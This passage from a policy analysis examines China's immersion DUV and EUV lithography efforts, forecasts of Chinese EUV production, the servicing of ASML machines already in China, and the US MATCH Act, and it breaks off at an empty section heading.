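Potkin's source called this mass production, which is too strong a term for five machines. Raaijmakers thinks they are more likely working prototypes. He also finds it very unlikely that an unknown company could suddenly build a machine fit for production. That objection is weaker if Aishengna did take over the SMEE and Yuliangsheng teams, because its engineers would already have put in years of work.

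Reports also disagree about deliveries. Potkin wrote on 28 July that the machines would arrive at the fabs later in the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered all five. By early December neither Aishengna nor its three customers had announced that a machine had qualified for production. Some fabs probably have machines on trial, but there is no public evidence that any of the machines is being used to make chips for sale.

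### From printing a pattern to running a production line

A fab usually qualifies a lithography machine in stages. Engineers first print test wafers and measure resolution, defects and alignment. They then use the machine to print one undemanding layer of a real product and compare the yield with that of wafers from a trusted machine. If the results are good, they use it for more layers and run it at full speed for months. Each round is slow because wafers take a long time to finish. SMIC's plan for the Yuliangsheng prototype allowed at least 15 months between the start of testing and use in production. On the same schedule, a machine delivered in late 2026 would enter production in 2028.

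Many of the problems appear only at speed. A lithography machine prints patches of up to 26 by 33 mm, and a wafer has room for about 80 of the largest. At 330 wafers an hour, the machine has 11 seconds for each wafer, or about 0.13 seconds for each patch. In that time the stage carrying the wafer has to accelerate, move steadily while a strip of light sweeps across the patch, and reverse direction for the next one. The mask moves at the same time, and their movements have to match to within about a nanometre.

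The water makes this harder because a fast-moving stage creates bubbles under the lens, which spoil the image, and leaves droplets on the wafer. According to Raaijmakers, the first wafers that research institutes exposed on ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, and ASML needed years to reduce the number enough for volume production. One of its solutions was a curtain of carbon dioxide that holds the water in place. ASML patented many of these solutions, so Chinese engineers can read how they work, although copying them would make it hard to sell the machines abroad.

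The optics have to remain stable meanwhile. Lens glass warms as it absorbs light, which shifts the focus and distorts the pattern, so the machine has to keep correcting for these changes. The laser has to hold its wavelength within an extremely narrow band, because the lens focuses different wavelengths at slightly different distances. Its energy has to stay constant too, or some lines will come out wider than others.

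Matching the overlay of a fab's ASML machines is hard because each lens distorts the image in its own way. A Chinese machine would have to reproduce those distortions, which Raaijmakers says takes years of calibration and software work.

Finally, the machine has to keep running. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that a machine still has to be qualified after it is delivered, and that running one around the clock for a year is very difficult. When a lithography machine stops, wafers pile up behind it. ASML has trained engineers and stocks of spare parts to get its customers' machines going again. Aishengna would have to build up both while still learning which parts of its own machine fail.

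### How it compares with ASML's machines

Aishengna has published no figures for speed or overlay.

| | Aishengna's machine | ASML NXT:1980i | ASML's newest immersion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | "28nm-class" in one exposure | half-pitch of about 40 nm | half-pitch of about 40 nm |
| Wafers an hour | not disclosed | 275 | 330 for deliveries in 2027 |
| Overlay on one machine | not disclosed | 1.50–2.40 nm | 1.50 nm or less |

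The figure of 330 wafers an hour is ASML's own target, according to *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026). Tom's Hardware gives the overlay of ASML's best immersion machines as 2.5 nm, which doesn't fit the Dutch thresholds. The 2.5 nm figure may be for layers printed on two different machines, which always align less well than layers printed on one.

"28nm-class" makes the Chinese machine look finer than ASML's, but it refers to the node. No machine with 193 nm light and water can print a half-pitch of 28 nm in one exposure. The finest wires in a 28nm chip have a pitch of about 90 nm, or a half-pitch of 45 nm, and with a k1 of 0.28 that requires a numerical aperture of

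0.28 × 193 nm / 45 nm ≈ 1.2.

ASML's machines reach a numerical aperture of 1.35, and the difference matters at 7nm. Double patterning on a machine with an aperture of 1.2 gives a pitch of 45 nm, which is too coarse for two of the metal layers in SMIC's latest process, with pitches of 38 and 40 nm. Tom's Hardware says the Chinese machine can reach 7nm with multipatterning, and in theory 5nm. To do that with SMIC's existing methods, the machine's lens would have to be nearly as good as ASML's. Otherwise SMIC would need quadruple patterning on more layers.

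Speed is just as uncertain. Raaijmakers says a commercially viable machine must process at least around 100 wafers an hour, and guesses that the Chinese one processes only a handful. He is right that Chinese announcements tend to give resolution or overlay but not speed.

### Parts from Japan

Many of the critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low target for 2026 to delays at the Japanese suppliers. No public list identifies these components. Japan could slow Aishengna down by restricting them. The jump to 20 machines in 2027 also looks optimistic, since it would require either much larger Japanese deliveries or Chinese parts that don't yet exist in production quality.

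The Chinese state has paid for work on at least one of the hardest components, the wafer stage. U-Precision, a Chinese stage maker, received 321 million yuan in grants in 2019, more than two and a half times its revenue that year, according to EqualOcean.

A fab with a completely Chinese lithography machine would still depend largely on Tokyo Electron's coaters and on foreign resist. Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the resist used in immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Resist also has a limited shelf life, so fabs can't stockpile it for years as they can machines.

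### Twenty-five machines

If Aishengna meets both targets, it will have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027. That is 28% of the roughly 90 that fabs in China received from ASML in 2024 alone. If each Chinese machine prints 100 wafers an hour and an NXT:1980i prints 275, the 25 are worth

25 × 100 / 275 ≈ 9

This would equal a tenth of one year's purchases of ASML machines. Time lost to repairs would reduce it further, and machines delivered late in 2027 would still be in validation at the end of the year.

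Finding buyers should be easier than finding parts, because Beijing's quota for Chinese equipment gives fabs a reason to order a domestic lithography machine even if it is slow.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five unqualified machines a year is not a commercial scale, so they do not contradict this forecast, though ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) suggested that it was out of date within a month. But if Aishengna delivers 20 in 2027 and fabs start using them in production, the mid-2030s will look too late, at least for 28nm chips.

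### How investors and analysts reacted

ASML's American shares fell more than 8% on 27 July and closed down 5.8%, Liu reports. Applied Materials and Lam Research also fell by about 7%, according to 钟's *中国国产DUV光刻机实现量产突破* (2026). Neither company makes lithography machines, so investors were apparently worried about competition from Chinese toolmakers in general, or nervous about expensive shares. Raaijmakers favours the second explanation. By mid-October ASML's American shares had risen nearly 70% since the start of the year, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

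JPMorgan's analysts wrote the day after the fall that making a handful of immersion machines is different from making ones suitable for high-volume production, where yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs matter, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Caixin reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and posed no competitive threat. He has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but Chinese fabs' renewed orders from ASML that quarter suggest they weren't counting on a domestic machine soon either.

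### What a mediocre machine is worth

JPMorgan's analysts judged the machine as a competitor to ASML, but it could be useful to China as insurance even if it can't compete. 钟 argues that even a machine comparable to ASML's from around 2010 makes Chinese fabs less vulnerable to a cut-off, and that building it teaches engineers skills they will need for EUV. Potkin points out that it would give fabs an alternative if Western governments further restricted exports or servicing.

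How well a Chinese machine would protect China against a complete cut-off depends on what China would need to replace. Fabs in China have received around 240 ASML immersion machines since 2022. Matching their output would take 660 Chinese machines running at 100 wafers an hour, or 33 years of production at the rate planned for 2027. A complete cut-off would therefore remain a serious threat to mature chip and memory production for a long time.

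AI chips need far fewer machines. Nikkei's sources put China's output of advanced chips in early 2026 at under 20,000 wafers a month. At 80 immersion exposures per wafer, and with each machine achieving 70% of its theoretical output, printing all of them would take

20,000 × 12 × 80 / (100 × 8,760 × 0.7) ≈ 31 machines.

Aishengna could build that many by early 2028 if it kept to its plan, but the machines would have to be good enough for 7nm. SMIC could make this easier by keeping its ASML machines for the dozen or so critical layers and using Chinese ones for the rest, provided the two kinds aligned well with each other.

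A cut-off would also change how fast the Chinese machine improves. When ASML couldn't make enough machines during the pandemic, TSMC bought simple lithography machines from Canon, as Raaijmakers recounts. Chinese fabs cut off from ASML would have more reason to accept a poor domestic machine. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it wants to keep its Chinese sales, but the argument is sound for a machine at this stage. Extra demand would help less with the missing Japanese parts, and if the cut-off covered those parts too, it could delay the machine by more than the new customers would speed it up.

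## China's EUV prototype

ASML said in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that no EUV machine has ever gone to a customer in China. The Dutch refusal to allow exports dates from 2019 and is the oldest and most complete of the controls on chipmaking tools. ASML has no competitor in EUV that could fill the orders instead. The ban also came before the first delivery, so Chinese fabs never had machines to run, strip for parts or copy.

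Smuggling an EUV machine would be hard. The most advanced models weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus, and ASML sells them to a handful of chipmakers that rely on it for service. Even so, the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that the rumour met with ridicule.

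### How the machine works

The light comes from droplets of molten tin about 30 micrometres wide, a third of the width of a hair, which a generator shoots through a vacuum chamber. A laser flattens each droplet into a disc with one pulse, then heats it to around 200,000°C with a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off light at 13.5 nm. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers this light. Tin debris would soon coat the collector, so hydrogen flows across it and carries the tin away as a gas.

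The machine then loses nearly all of the light it has made. Its mirrors consist of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and even a very good one reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it. If the light bounces ten times between the collector and the wafer, the share that arrives is

0.70¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

With mirrors that reflect 65%, the share would be 1.3%, less than half as much. A toolmaker with slightly worse mirrors therefore needs a light source twice as powerful to print the same number of wafers.

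The mask is a mirror too, with the circuit pattern in an absorbing material on top. Light has to strike it at a slight angle, so the absorber casts small shadows that the fab must correct for. A flaw buried in the mask's reflecting layers can ruin the same spot on every chip.

EUV also needs its own resists. One photon at 13.5 nm carries 193 / 13.5 ≈ 14 times as much energy as a photon at 193 nm, so the same dose of energy contains only a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, random variation in how many reach each feature matters more, and a tiny contact hole that receives too few may not open.

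Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and each takes months to produce. Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers, and Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply most of the blank plates for masks. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. Zeiss does this work in a subsidiary that is 24.9% owned by ASML and deals only with ASML. A Chinese toolmaker would therefore struggle to order these parts even if governments dropped their controls.

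### The machine in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Most of the account comes from two people with knowledge of the project.

The team included former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and found former colleagues working there under aliases. China had been recruiting chip specialists from abroad since 2019, with bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

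The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. The prototype also reportedly contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it knew of no such reports. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk. They earn a bonus when they succeed.

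The prototype generates EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the reports, and the sources did not mention any patterns printed on wafers. It fills almost a whole factory floor because the engineers failed to match the size of ASML's machine and built theirs many times larger to get more power. Its main weakness is its optics. An institute in Changchun got the machine running by feeding the light into the optical system, but the team has not been able to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss.

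The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. A laboratory can meet either target by making a few chips, long before a fab could use the machine for production.

### What has happened in 2026

There is no public sign that the prototype has made a chip since then. In September, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) still described it as producing light but no chips. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography but gave no dates, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

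A separate company, Langdao Silex, grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. In October it showed a prototype light source with more than 15 watts of output and, by its own count, 90% Chinese components (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). The company's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation (EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the page describes the model on display. Staff at the exhibition expected mass production in three to five years.

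ASML needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour on its first machine for volume production. If output rises in proportion to power, 15 watts would print

125 × 15 / 250 ≈ 7.5 wafers an hour.

Langdao's source turns about 1.5% of the laser's power into EUV light. At that efficiency, producing 250 watts of EUV light would take a laser of about 17 kilowatts. The source would also have to run for months rather than days.

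*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two Korean professors on why China publicises prototypes. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China does so partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. These explanations fit Langdao's exhibition stand better than the Shenzhen project, which China tried to keep secret.

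### Other ways to make the light

Chinese groups are working on at least three kinds of EUV light source. A forum thread, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, reproduces an article that lists their publications. In December 2023, the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics described its work on the laser method, which ASML uses, in *Laser & Optoelectronics Progress*. Lin Nan, who used to work on light sources at ASML, leads a team there that filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

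In April 2023, Xuan Hongwen's team at a research institute in Guangdong published a paper in the *Chinese Journal of Lasers* on raising the power and efficiency of a discharge source. In this type of source, a small laser vaporises tin, and a strong electric current turns the vapour into plasma. This avoids the need for a huge laser, but the electrodes sit right beside the plasma, so they overheat and wear out as the power rises.

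Tsinghua University's project would use a particle accelerator. Electrons circling in a ring give off light when magnets bend their path, but the light waves are normally out of step and mostly don't reinforce each other. In steady-state microbunching, a laser gathers the electrons into clumps shorter than the wavelength of the light they will produce. The waves then add up, and the power from a clump of *n* electrons grows with *n*² instead of *n*. One ring might supply several lithography machines without using tin, which dirties the mirrors. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing, but a ring that can supply a fab is a long way off.

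All three methods still need mirrors, masks and a precise wafer stage. Success with any of them would leave China's optics problem unsolved.

### How long ASML took

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1997 | A research consortium, EUV LLC, begins commercial development; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML completes the NXE:3100, its first full prototype |
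| 2017–2018 | ASML ships its first machines for volume production |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC begin using EUV for 7nm-class chips |
| 2020 | TSMC begins 5nm production with EUV |

Low and colleagues use this history to estimate when China will have EUV machines in large-scale commercial use at 5nm. The industry as a whole took 23 years, from 1997 to 2020. Counting 23 years from 2015, when a Chinese industrial plan made EUV a goal, gives 2038. Counting from 2021, when Huawei and its partners began serious work, gives 2044.

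Their other method compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's earlier machines. They judge the prototype roughly equal to the demonstration machines of 2006–2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5nm production. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

That match may overstate China's progress, since the Shenzhen machine depends on salvaged foreign parts and may never have printed a pattern. Matching it to ASML's 2001 prototype instead makes the gap to 5nm 19 years, which would put China at 5nm in 2044. Low and colleagues offer their dates as a starting point, to be adjusted for differences between China's position and ASML's.

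### What could make China faster

China can skip many of ASML's dead ends, such as fueling the light source with liquid xenon, which ASML tried before settling on tin. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML employee, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "no doubt" technically feasible and that only the timing was uncertain.

The former ASML engineers probably matter even more. In a 2021 CSET survey, which Low and colleagues cite, seven industry experts rated skilled people as about as important to Chinese toolmaking as money, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China has hacked ASML several times, but stolen drawings are less useful without people who understand them.

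Money constrains China less than it did ASML, whose suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable. Second-hand parts also help, because engineers can test a light source or a wafer stage before a Chinese company can make everything around it. But salvaged parts can equip only a prototype, not a production line that makes dozens of identical machines.

Low and colleagues are unsure how much AI will help China build an EUV machine. Such a machine runs on millions of lines of code, and AI could write much of China's version and improve the simulations behind its optics. ASML had no such help, so China may progress faster than ASML's history suggests. Coating and measuring a mirror would still take time in a laboratory.

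### What could make China slower

China's optics industry has not yet caught up even in immersion lithography, the older technology. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's most advanced immersion machine uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Chinese engineers still depend on German lenses, they are unlikely to be close to making EUV mirrors.

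Many of China's component makers began as university projects, whereas Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before EUV existed. A delay in one part can hold up the whole machine. Chinese companies have also barely begun work on EUV resist, so a domestic machine might still need Japanese resist for every wafer it prints.

The toolmaker also needs a good fab as a partner. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML and tested its machines for years. SMIC has less experience at the most advanced nodes, and its engineers may not be able to tell whether a wafer failed because of the lithography machine or another step. Controls on deposition, etching and inspection tools make such tests even harder.

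Copying and recruitment are therefore likely to save China the most time in building its first full prototype, which took ASML nine years from 2001. They would save less time in making the machine powerful and reliable enough for daily production, which took ASML the following decade.

### When China will have production EUV

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has commented on the gap repeatedly, including in Fortune (2024) and DIGITIMES's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports his latest estimate. A Zeiss executive gave a similar estimate in September, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026).

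| Date | Who | Forecast or claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chinese government roadmap | Domestic EUV machines by 2030 |
| July 2024 | Fouquet, ASML | China will struggle to recreate EUV |
| February 2025 | Fouquet, ASML | A gap of 10–15 years |
| March 2025 | TechPowerUp | SMIC is already working with Huawei to integrate EUV machines |
| December 2025 | People close to the Shenzhen project | Working chips by 2028 officially, 2030 realistically |
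| March 2026 | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| June 2026 | Low and colleagues | Large-scale 5nm production in 2037–2044, from ASML's history alone |
| September 2026 | UBS, an investment bank | No Chinese EUV machine likely within ten years |
| September 2026 | Zeiss executive | China is about 15 years behind |
| November 2026 | Fouquet, ASML | China is 10–15 years behind |

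The claim from March 2025 was wrong or very premature, since SMIC still makes its newest chips with immersion machines. The 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025. SMIC was testing one that year but did not expect to use it in production before 2027, so the roadmap's 2030 date for EUV looks doubtful. When Fouquet said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years", the Shenzhen prototype was already producing light. He may still be right about a commercial machine, but ASML's confidence was not a reliable sign of how far the project had got.

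Estimates of how many years China is "behind" are ambiguous. Fouquet's 10–15 years could mean a constant gap with TSMC, which began 5nm production with EUV in 2020. China would then reach that stage in 2030–2035. If he means that China needs another 10–15 years, it would get there in 2036–2041. The later dates fit better with UBS's comparison, as summarized by TrendForce, of China today with ASML around 2004, some 15 years before mass production. Fouquet's figure is too high as a measure of the chips themselves, because SMIC was selling 7nm chips four years after TSMC. He also has reasons to stress the gap, since doing so reassures ASML's shareholders and supports his argument that a complete cut-off would be counterproductive.

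The early and late forecasts mostly describe different achievements. A prototype could make its first working chips around 2030 and still be years from running in a fab. If China then needed the ten years that ASML took from its first full prototype to 5nm production, it would reach volume production around 2040, or around 2035 if it needed half as long. Volume production therefore seems most likely in the second half of the 2030s, by which time the ban would have held for more than 16 years.

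### What China would gain by then

By the late 2030s the leading fabs will probably use high-NA EUV, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. ASML delivered the first full-specification EXE:5200B, a high-NA model, in 2025, according to ASML's *In conversation with our CEO, Christophe Fouquet*. An older article from EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, put the price of a high-NA machine at about $350 million, against $180–200 million for a standard one. With a k1 of 0.28, the finest half-pitch in one exposure is

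0.28 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 ≈ 6.9 nm,

compared with 11.5 nm on a standard EUV machine. A Chinese fab with standard EUV could make up the difference with double patterning, as SMIC does today with immersion machines, but it would have far less ground to make up.

Standard EUV would still be very useful to China. TSMC makes its 2nm chips with it, so SMIC could in time use the same kind of machine to go well beyond 5nm. At 5nm, EUV would mainly lower costs and improve yield, because SMIC may reach a similar density without it before 2030.

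Even a slow machine could make a difference for AI chips. Suppose it prints 50 wafers an hour, works half the time and exposes 14 layers on each 5nm wafer. In a year it could handle

50 × 8,760 × 0.5 / 14 ≈ 15,600 wafers.

That would be enough for roughly 270,000 to 410,000 accelerators, at the 17 to 26 per wafer estimated for Huawei's Ascend 950. Three or four such machines could print the EUV layers for as many accelerators as Huawei probably shipped in 2026.

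Catching up in total computing power would take far more. 快科技 reports that ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. Eighty ASML machines printing 220 wafers an hour can match the output of about 350 Chinese machines printing 50 an hour, not counting the Chinese machines' idle time.

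## Servicing the machines China already has, and the MATCH Act

The EUV ban came before any EUV machine had reached China, but Chinese fabs have received around 240 immersion DUV machines since 2022. Those are enough to make AI chips well into the 2030s if someone keeps them running. Ending sales would do little to limit that output soon, but ending maintenance might. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require foreign companies to get a licence to service the machines, whereas its first version would have banned servicing them.

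### What the engineers do

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at Chinese fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and swap parts, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Some parts wear out on a schedule. An immersion machine gets its 193 nm light from an excimer laser, which uses up its gas and eventually has to be replaced. Replacing it takes at least one ASML engineer, and the new laser comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

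Calibration matters most for advanced chips. A machine whose overlay has drifted by a few nanometres can still print the coarse layers of a mature chip, but it may ruin the finest layers of a 7nm one. A machine that isn't serviced could therefore become useless for making AI chips long before it stops working.

The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly, to cover installation, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice on how to maintain a tool.

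ASML earns fairly little from servicing and upgrading machines in China. Its Chinese revenue in 2024 was €10.2 billion, of which about €8.9 billion came from selling machines (41% of its €21.8 billion in machine sales worldwide). That leaves roughly €1.3 billion for servicing and upgrades, or less than 5% of its total sales. ChinaTalk says servicing in China provides as much as 25% of some companies' income, but ASML's share is far lower. A ban would also cost ASML machine sales, because few fabs would buy a new machine that its maker couldn't maintain.

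### Who can service Chinese fabs now

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service tools at advanced Chinese fabs without a US licence. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service tools at these fabs, even tools they can no longer sell there. An ASML or Tokyo Electron engineer can therefore work on a 7nm line that an American competitor has had to leave.

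The Dutch government could restrict much of this work without a new law. Its control list includes software, know-how and specially designed parts for the immersion machines it covers, so the government could refuse licences for all three. It would have less control over parts already in China and engineers who live there.

### How long the machines would last

Estimates of how quickly the fleet would fail are vague, and none of the three here gives a failure rate. CNAS expects significant deterioration within a year. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the tools at advanced fabs would be inoperable by then. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, says the bill could make Huawei's fleet obsolete "within a few years".

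The best real test of whether American tools keep working without their makers' support began in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from advanced Chinese fabs. In late 2023, SMIC was making the 7nm processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, and two years later it introduced a denser process. If its American etching, deposition and inspection tools had stopped working within a year, SMIC's 7nm production should have been in serious trouble by late 2023.

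This makes a sudden halt look unlikely, but the question remains open for lithography. The US government licensed some sales to SMIC after 2020, and SMIC could replace some American tools with Japanese or Chinese ones. SMIC has no substitute for an immersion machine, and ASML's engineers never left.

The number of machines China can afford to lose also matters. At 80 immersion exposures per wafer, and with each machine achieving 70% of its theoretical output, printing 20,000 advanced wafers a month would take

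20,000 × 12 × 80 / (275 × 8,760 × 0.7) ≈ 11 machines.

That is about a twentieth of the machines delivered since 2022. If half of the working machines failed every year (an invented rate), 15 of 240 would still work after four years, enough for 20,000 wafers a month. If four fifths failed every year, the fleet would fall below 11 machines in just under two years.

China's plans for growth are more vulnerable. The reported target of 100,000 wafers a month would take about 57 machines, and even at the slower failure rate, China would have fewer working machines than that early in the third year.

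These figures leave out several things that could help or hurt China. Fabs could strip broken machines for parts, which would slow the decline. But stripping wouldn't help much with parts that wear out at about the same rate on every machine, such as those in the laser. Some of the surviving machines might also be too inaccurate for 7nm. Moving the best machines to AI chip production would take them from memory and mature-chip lines, so those lines would probably shrink first.

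### Chinese engineers and third-party parts

Most of the engineers who service foreign tools in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit them locally, and toolmakers also often use subcontractors. ChinaTalk argues that if the companies left, the same people could keep fixing the machines at a higher salary. However, some specialised jobs still need engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere, and local staff would lose access to ASML's software and experts.

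Parts would be harder to replace than people. Unauthorised copies of tool parts are common throughout the chip industry, and a copied valve or seal may be good enough. Lasers are much harder to copy, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, could try to supply them.

It is also unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers if ASML had to stop. ChinaTalk thinks the bill could be read either way and expects the Trump administration to enforce only the minimum. Exempting lasers would remove one of the strongest parts of a servicing ban.

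A ban would therefore probably cause a gradual loss of output and accuracy instead of a sudden shutdown. Etching and deposition would be least affected, since Chinese companies already make alternative tools. The effect on lithography would be greatest, though perhaps not for two or three years if fabs have stockpiled enough parts.

### What the bill would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors from both parties. "MATCH" comes from its full title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The original text sets out this sequence:

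1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the tools and facilities it covers.
2. American diplomats ask allied countries that make such tools to adopt matching controls.
3. After 150 days, the departments either certify that every ally has done so or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. The United States then imposes its own controls on tools from the countries on that list.

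A tool is covered if no country of concern, such as China, makes a comparable one in high volume. The original bill also names certain tools, including every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its overlay accuracy. Its list of facilities includes any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, along with sites that belong to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker. It also includes companies that have a joint research agreement with one of them. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt as long as they remain foreign-owned.

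The MATCH Act would control foreign-made tools on the basis of their American content. Any amount is enough, and so is a single chip presumed to be made with American technology. The US government already applies this basis to some Chinese buyers but exempts its allies, and the bill would in effect end that exemption for allies that didn't comply. ChinaTalk says a company that defied the controls could be fined, lose access to American technology or even have assets seized.

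The law would expire after five years.

### From a ban to a licence

The first version alarmed both American and foreign toolmakers. One expert called it a "runaway train", according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). Baumgartner offered a narrower text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on 22 April.

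| Provision | Bill of 2 April | Substitute of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Exports of covered tools to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no stated policy of denial |
| New countrywide controls | Immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and others | Mainly immersion DUV |
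| Companies named or identified by law | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, for sites already under US controls |

Huawei and Hua Hong gained less from this than it appears from the table. The substitute keeps the general rule for fabs that make advanced chips, so any such fab they run is still covered. It also keeps Chinese toolmakers on the list.

The change to servicing is much bigger. A policy of denial would have required officials to refuse ASML's applications, whereas the substitute would let them approve every one. Reuters reads the text this way, though one clause is ambiguous. That clause requires an annual certification that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard", and it comes just after a clause requiring a presumption of denial for exports. It could mean that the same presumption applies to servicing, or only that American and allied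 officials must treat applications alike.

The substitute also tells officials to consider controlling important components, such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers. Such controls could limit repairs even while officials licensed the engineers.

The extra time for allies would also give China more time to stockpile. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the 240 days would run until late August 2027, and an extension could add two months. Baumgartner's text requires officials who want an extension to say what they are doing to prevent stockpiling, but it doesn't restrict shipments during the first 240 days. Chinese fabs bought heavily before earlier deadlines, and spare parts are much easier to store than lithography machines.

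### Progress through Congress

The House committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. In June Baumgartner submitted a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment kept the 240 days and the servicing licence but allowed officials to keep their findings about allies confidential, which might make a compromise with the Dutch easier.

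The Senate has taken a harder line. Its original bill includes a policy of denying servicing licences, according to U.S. Congress records. In July, senators were preparing to add it and two bills on AI chips to their version of the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American Compass says the text that went in is stronger than the one the House committee passed. In August, the group and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three measures (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

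Attaching the bill to the defence package gives it a good chance of passing, because Congress passes a defence package every year. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed "a slate of bills" on advanced chip sales to China for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The report doesn't name the MATCH Act, but it describes the measures as ones committee members want in the package. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that a few days later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, urged colleagues to pass export controls in the defence bill without delay.

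The MATCH Act could still miss this year's package. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). He still expects enough support for limits on advanced chip technology. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill.

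### The sponsors' case

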